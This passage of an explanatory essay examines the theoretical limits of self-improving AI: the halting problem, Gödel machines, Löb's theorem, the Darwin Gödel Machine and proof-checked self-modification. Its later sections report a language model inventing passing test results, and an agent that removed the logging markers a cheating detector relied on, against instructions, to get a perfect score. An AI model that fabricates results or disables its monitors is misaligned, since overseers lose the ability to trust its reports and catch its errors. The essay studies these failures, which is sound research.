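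Yudkowsky also doubts that outside input adds much to what a mind could in principle learn about mathematics. A mind with unlimited memory and no outside input could imagine every possible message of a given length, along with its own reaction to each. This argument hardly applies to a mind with limited time, since reading someone else's short article is much easier than imagining all the possible ones.

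A closed mind also can't find out which of many possible worlds it is in. However well it reasons, it can't work out whether it is raining in Paris without outside information. Yudkowsky accepts this, and it may be the most important reason for a mind to observe the world. But this limit would exist even if the halting problem were solvable.

None of this removes the limit. Yudkowsky expected that no self-improving mind without input could find BB(100). He guessed that even a civilisation that grew forever might never agree on a busy beaver number beyond BB(15) or BB(20).

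### How much can improvement achieve?

Yampolskiy argues that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem. If it rewrites itself and the new version solves the problem, then the rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all. This closely resembles the argument about S, but the conclusion is too strong. By the same reasoning, a child who will learn French in ten years can speak it now. Yudkowsky mocks this reasoning as the claim that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". Yampolskiy's argument shows only that the starting program determines which problems all its versions together will ever solve.

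The versions can keep getting better for ever. For example, if T is sound, each theory after T in the sequence T, T₁, T₂ and so on settles a case the previous theory couldn't, by proving that some program never halts. A reasoner that moved through these theories would keep solving more cases, but some would always be beyond all its versions.

New axioms can also make a reasoner faster at proving things it could already prove. Gödel announced a result of this kind in 1936, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski gave a short proof of a general version in 1971. Let T be the reasoner's original theory, let A be the axiom "T is consistent", and take any statement B. With A as an axiom, the proof of "A or B" takes a line or two. Without it, T can prove "A or B" only if T together with "not A" proves B. Suppose we could compute a limit on how much longer T's proofs can be than the proofs that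 use A. Then we could find out whether T together with "not A" proves B by checking every proof in T up to that limit. But no program can decide what a consistent theory containing arithmetic proves, so no computable limit exists on how much the new axiom shortens some proofs.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, is more optimistic than Yampolskiy. Critics had called the idea that a machine could improve itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". They cited programs such as Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which learned impressively at first and then stalled. Hall replies that those programs were below some threshold of ability, beyond which learning can continue indefinitely.

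One of Hall's reasons is Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No program can carry out the method exactly, but Hall sees no barrier to ever-better approximations. He infers that no impossibility theorem could stop a learner at any fixed level. This is right about approximations, and a program can likewise keep getting closer to Ω from below. But Chaitin's bound does set a fixed limit on knowing Ω's digits, because the program can establish only finitely many of them, however close its estimate is.

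Hall finds the example of science more convincing. Individual scientists forget things, get stuck in their ways and die, but there is no obvious upper limit on what the scientific community can learn. If people can build a machine as capable as one scientist, they can build a community of them. This is a good argument that learning can continue indefinitely, but it doesn't show that the community would escape the limit. A community of programs is also a program, so there is a D for it too.

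Most of Yampolskiy's other obstacles have little to do with the halting problem, and some may matter sooner. A compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, can speed itself up by compiling its own code. Yampolskiy suggests the first round might give a gain of 20%, the second 3%, and later rounds nothing. Physics limits how fast any computer can run, and a program that plays checkers perfectly can't get better at it. Small errors could also build up from one version to the next.

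Judging whether a new version is better is also hard, because a change might make a system better at chess but worse at poker. Yampolskiy points out that Rice's theorem is an obstacle if the system picks new versions by searching through arbitrary programs, but less of one if it designs them for a purpose. He also lists Löb's theorem, which restricts what a system can prove about the soundness of its own reasoning. That restriction would be a serious obstacle for a system that refused to change without a proof that the change was safe.

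## Must a self-modifying system prove that each change is good?

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. Later researchers found that such a system has trouble justifying even some obviously safe changes. The self-modifying systems that people have built test their changes instead of proving them worthwhile.

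### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with one program that deals with the world, perhaps not very well, and another that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its surroundings, and its *utility function*, a formula for how much reward it can expect over the rest of its lifetime. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code and a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace all of its code, including the proof searcher.

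If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching, so the utility of that choice already accounts for any better rewrite it might find later. A proof that the machine should switch now therefore also shows that waiting isn't worth it. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, within the limits of what can be proved from the axioms.

The machine has to ignore any change it can't prove is an improvement. Suppose its utility function includes a huge penalty for overlooking a contradiction in its own axioms, so it spends half its time looking for one. If the axioms are consistent, the machine would do better to delete this search. But a proof that the deletion is worthwhile would also prove that the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, so the machine never deletes the search. A real machine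 would also miss every improvement whose proof takes too long to find.

Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, because he thinks that if a rewrite has no proof, "humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong, since people often adopt things that work without being able to prove that they will. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked.

*A flaw in the Gödel Machine may provide a formal justification* suggests that when the machine can't prove anything about a change, it should copy itself and let only one copy make the change. This would be useful if copying takes few resources and the benefits show up quickly. It wouldn't settle the example above. The copy that stopped looking for contradictions would do better every day, but however long that continued, it wouldn't show that there are no contradictions.

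### Trusting a successor that reasons in the same way

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares studied an agent very similar to a Gödel machine. The agent has a default action and a component that suggests alternatives. It follows a suggestion only if the suggestion comes with a proof, in some theory T, that it is at least as good as the default. If we believe that T proves only true statements, we can conclude that the agent never does worse than its default.

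Now suppose the agent is considering whether to build a successor with the same design. It would like to use the same argument that we did:

1. The successor departs from its default only if T proves that the new action is good.
2. If T proves that an action is good, then it is good.
3. Therefore, whenever the successor departs from its default, the new action will be good.

The agent can prove step 1 by reading the successor's code. Step 2 is a problem because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. *Löb's theorem* applies to any theory T that contains ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. If T proves "if T proves B, then B is true" for some statement B, then T also proves B.

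The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves B, then B is true". Let U be T with the extra axiom "B is false". U can then prove that T does not prove B. But if T doesn't prove B, adding "B is false" to T causes no contradiction, so U proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, U is inconsistent. Adding "B is false" to T therefore leads to a contradiction, so T proves B.

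Let B be the statement "action a is good". Löb's theorem implies that T can prove step 2 for an action only if it can already prove that the action is good. If T proved step 2 for every action, it would prove that every action is good, including disastrous ones. An agent with a sound theory therefore can't complete the argument. It could instead check in advance everything the successor might do, but people usually want a more capable successor because it will think of things the agent can't.

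Fallenstein and Soares show that giving the agent step 2 as an axiom leads to what they call the *procrastination paradox*. In their example, an agent wants a button to be pressed but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its unchanged future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. The button gets pressed either way, so the agent doesn't need to press it now. It reasons like this every time and never presses the button. An agent that uses ZFC can't complete this reasoning, so it presses the button.

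### Why this is a different problem from Rice's theorem

Engineers can get around Rice's theorem by choosing a successor that is easy to verify and requiring a proof with every change. Even for a system that follows this policy, Löb's theorem causes trouble with one particular successor. We can see that this successor is safe if we trust T, but the agent can't use our argument to prove it.

It isn't clear how much this matters in practice. Software verifiers usually prove details about a program, for example that a number decreases on every pass through a loop, and they can do this without proving that their own theory is sound. A self-modifying system could do the same as long as it understood its successors in detail. This gets harder if a successor will design its own successor using methods nobody has invented yet. The system may then have to rely on the general argument that each version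 builds only what it has proved safe.

People manage without proving that their own reasoning is sound, but they don't rewrite their own minds a billion times, as a self-modifying system might. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, we would expect about a thousand of the billion to do so. Fallenstein and Soares accept that a realistic agent wouldn't reason about the world in formal logic. They still expect self-improving systems to use something like formal proof for tasks that require very high confidence in a successor's code.

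### Partial remedies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013 and discussed a simple way to postpone it. Start with ZFC as T₀ and build T₁, T₂ and so on, each time adding a reflection principle, which is the assumption that whatever the previous theory proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can then trust a successor that uses T₆, which can trust one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent is left with T₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way.

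Fallenstein and Soares also report a more promising result, an endless sequence of sound theories in which each theory can prove that the next is reliable about certain kinds of statement. This lets an agent justify any number of rewrites, but only using statements such as "at no time does the system destroy the world", where a program can check the claim for any given time. Fallenstein and Soares sketch how to put an agent's goal into this form by giving rewards less weight the further in the future they are.

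Another approach is to use probabilities instead of proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Avoiding the theorem isn't enough by itself, because an earlier probabilistic system ran into almost the same form of the procrastination paradox.

Demski and colleagues sketch conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would have no reason to modify itself. If the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once, and how well it does depends only on its outward behaviour, it gains nothing by modifying itself, because it could have chosen the resulting behaviour directly. But no realistic agent could plan everything in advance. For an agent that makes one decision at a time, their proof needs a further assumption, which they call "bold and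 unjustifiable" and which amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.

### Trial instead of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that in practice nobody can prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. A new tool for running tests, for instance, might help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another. Their system therefore makes changes without proof and tests the results, much as natural selection does.

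It starts with a single coding agent, which is a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round has three steps:

- The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours those with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
- The parent goes through the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code.
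- The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software. The original agent had solved 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had started making several attempts at a task and picking the best.

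Zhang and colleagues also tried leaving out parts of the method. When the original agent made all the changes, the gains soon tapered off. Without an archive, the system always had to build on its latest version, so one bad change made later progress harder. The line of agents that led to the best one on SWE-bench included two drops in score, so keeping only immediate improvements would have ended that line early.

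Some of the improvement clearly carried over to another benchmark and another language model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, although it had never been tested on Polyglot while evolving. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its language model with a newer one, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, while the original agent with the same new model scored 19%. However, the system couldn't change its language model or the procedure for choosing parents.

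### What the tests can show

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from inventing test results. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a program's tests and that they had all passed, when it hadn't run anything. To detect this, the researchers' code added special markers to the log whenever the agent used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool's output.

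One agent got a perfect score after only two changes by removing the code that added the markers the detector looked for, despite instructions not to change the markers. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer catch it. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see it.

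Even without cheating, selection can make an agent look better than it is. The best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used to compare agents, but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. We expect some drop whenever we pick the highest of many noisy scores.

Tests like these are good evidence that an agent is better on average at the kind of task they contain, but much weaker evidence that it will never do something harmful. An agent that does no harm on 200 randomly chosen tasks could still easily be harmful on 1% of such tasks, and the tests may be poor evidence of how it would behave in other situations. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in isolation with a time limit and saw no harmful behaviour, but they warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could make an agent less and less safe.

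Researchers have since extended this method. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by all its descendants rather than just its own score, since a mediocre programmer may still be good at producing better ones. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share their experience. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. These changes may help to find better agents, but a good test score still doesn't prove that a modification is good.

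### Will a safe system still be safe after its next change?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system already known to be safe will still be safe after it modifies itself. He treats self-modification as a rule that turns the text of each version into the text of the next. He proves that, for certain rules and safety properties, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change would preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status. He infers the claim about systems already known to be safe from this result.

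His own example shows that this doesn't follow. In it, the property is halting on every input, and the rule turns any program into one that runs forever on every input except 0. No program has the property after that change, so if we know that a program has it now, we know that the change will destroy it. The only undecidable question here is whether the program has the property now.

A different example does give the result he wants. For any program p and input x, we can build a system that does nothing at first, then replaces itself with a program that simulates p on x and then deletes a file. The first version is safe, and the second is safe if and only if p runs forever on x. So no algorithm can tell, for every system of this kind, whether it will stay safe.

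Gumbau Mezquita also considers having a second AI supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on. He argues that a supervisor weaker than the system it watches will miss some harmful changes, while one strong enough to miss none is itself a general, self-modifying AI that needs a supervisor. Adding more supervisors therefore still leaves the top one uncertified.

This is a good objection to a stack in which every supervisor keeps changing without proof. But the weak supervisors in his argument only check what a system does on a limited set of inputs. A proof checker can confirm a claim about every input, even if the checker is far simpler than the program, and it doesn't have to modify itself. The stack can therefore end with a fixed checker. People still have to trust that checker, but they don't have to predict how it will change.

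### A system that accepts only proved changes

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. There are simple counterexamples. If the nth version of a system just prints the number n, its behaviour never stops changing, yet we can easily prove that no version will delete a file. A more useful counterexample is a system that can propose any change to itself but needs a proof before making it:

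```
repeat:
    run R until it proposes a new version N with a proof
    if the checker accepts the proof that N is safe:
        replace R with N
```

Here "safe" means that N never deletes the file and never interferes with this loop or its checker. Every later version is safe if the first version is safe, the checker works correctly and the checker's theory is sound. N doesn't start running until the checker has accepted a proof that N is safe, so an unchecked version is never in control.

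Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because each proof is only about N. The loop will check N's successors when N proposes them, so N's proof doesn't have to show that N will choose them well. The system's builders trust the checker's theory, so they can conclude that all its versions will be safe. The system can't use that theory to prove the theory sound, so it can't justify a new checker by arguing that everything the new checker accepts will be safe. We could forbid changes to the checker, or allow a new one only with a proof that it accepts nothing the old one would reject.

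Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restrictions of this kind can take a system outside his theorem. He rightly points out that the system will miss safe changes whose proofs are too hard to find, and that it has to wait while the checker works. He also describes such a system as no longer fully general, because he reserves that term for systems that can modify themselves without restriction. With that definition, his conclusion leaves open that a system could be certified by giving up only the changes it can't prove safe, rather than all changes.

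This design requires less proof than a Gödel machine does, because the system has to prove only that a change is safe and can find out by trial whether it is useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine could work this way. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part that the system can't modify, which would evaluate the rest and be able to stop it. If they had required a proof that every use of a tool would still add the markers to the log, the checker would have rejected the agent that removed the markers, but it wouldn't have stopped an agent from cheating in a way the requirement didn't cover.
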